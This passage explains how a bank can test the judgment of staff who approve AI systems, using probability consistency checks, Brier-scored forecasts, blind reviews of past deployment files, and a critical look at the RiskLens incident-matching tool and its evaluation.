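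The bank can't wait until 2030 to learn whether an approver who quotes such figures has good judgment, but it can check now whether his probabilities are consistent. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were unrelated, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against that calculation, because the catastrophes are probably related and they didn't ask for a combined figure. An approver who estimates ten separate risks of a new system should be able to give a combined figure and explain how he got it. A combined risk lower than one of the separate risks is impossible, so it would reveal a problem immediately, though consistent figures can still be wrong.

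### Scored forecasts

An approver can build a track record faster by making predictions that resolve in weeks or months. Before signing, the head of credit risk could write down the probability that loan officers will overturn more than 5% of the system's refusals in the first quarter, that the supplier will report a serious fault, or that complaints will double. Barrett and colleagues suggest an even faster version, in which the approver records a prediction and a confidence level before receiving each result from a red team, a group that tries to make the system fail.

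The bank can score these forecasts with the Brier score, but it needs a baseline to compare them against. If nine out of ten systems pass a certain check, someone who says 90% every time will score about 0.09 without reading anything. The approver has shown skill only if his score is lower than that.

Ten forecasts for each of four systems make forty a year, though they carry less information than forty unrelated ones. One surprise, such as a fall in house prices, can spoil several at once. If outcomes for the same system correlate at 0.2, the forty forecasts are worth roughly:

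40 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 14

An approver should forecast results both for systems he approved and for systems that colleagues or other companies have decided to use, partly because he can't influence the results of the latter. Somebody else should decide whether his predictions about his own systems came true, because an approver who predicted few complaints has a reason to define "complaint" narrowly.

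Good forecasts don't guarantee good approvals. A person may correctly estimate a 10% chance of serious harm and still approve the system without conditions. The bank therefore also has to assess the decisions people make based on their forecasts.

### Past deployments with the outcome withheld

An examiner can test the decision itself by giving the approver files from earlier deployments, each as it stood on the day of approval. The examiner removes names and anything written later, and includes some deployments that went well and some that failed. For each one, the approver decides whether to approve it, sets conditions and says what evidence is missing.

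A panel should agree in advance what a competent approver would notice in each file, and approvers should be marked against that rather than by what eventually happened, because good decisions can turn out badly. The panel, like the approver, should preferably not know the outcome. For example, a lender might have tested a scoring system on customers who applied at a branch and then used it for online applicants. The panel would expect the approver to ask for results from online applicants or to limit the approval. It should also mark down an approver who demands six months of extra tests for every system, including the sound ones.

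Real files are better than news reports, which usually describe the failure in detail but not what the approver could have known. A bank with few failures of its own might exchange anonymised files with other banks. It should avoid famous cases, because an approver who recognises one will be recalling how it ended rather than judging the file.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that could help the examiner find cases. It compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents on features such as technology, field of use and type of user, and lists the most relevant incidents. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A good exercise for a bank might similarly come from outside banking. The evidence that the tool chooses well is limited. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated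 its suggestions above those of a simpler text search in 86.2% of comparisons, but GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train the tool. One of the researchers checked a sample of 50 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 students and researchers who knew AI to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use the tool, and revise the plan if they wished. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including completeness, rigour and their own confidence. Tang and colleagues point out that the study had no control group. Participants might have been just as pleased after spending the same time revising their plans without the tool, or might have given higher ratings because they knew the study was about a new tool. The ratings also don't show whether the revised plans would have caught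 more real risks.

To find that out, the researchers could randomly assign people to use the tool or to spend the same amount of time with only the product file. Judges who didn't know which group each plan came from could then count how many risks from a list agreed beforehand appeared in each plan. A bank could use the same design to test whether a training course makes its approvers better.
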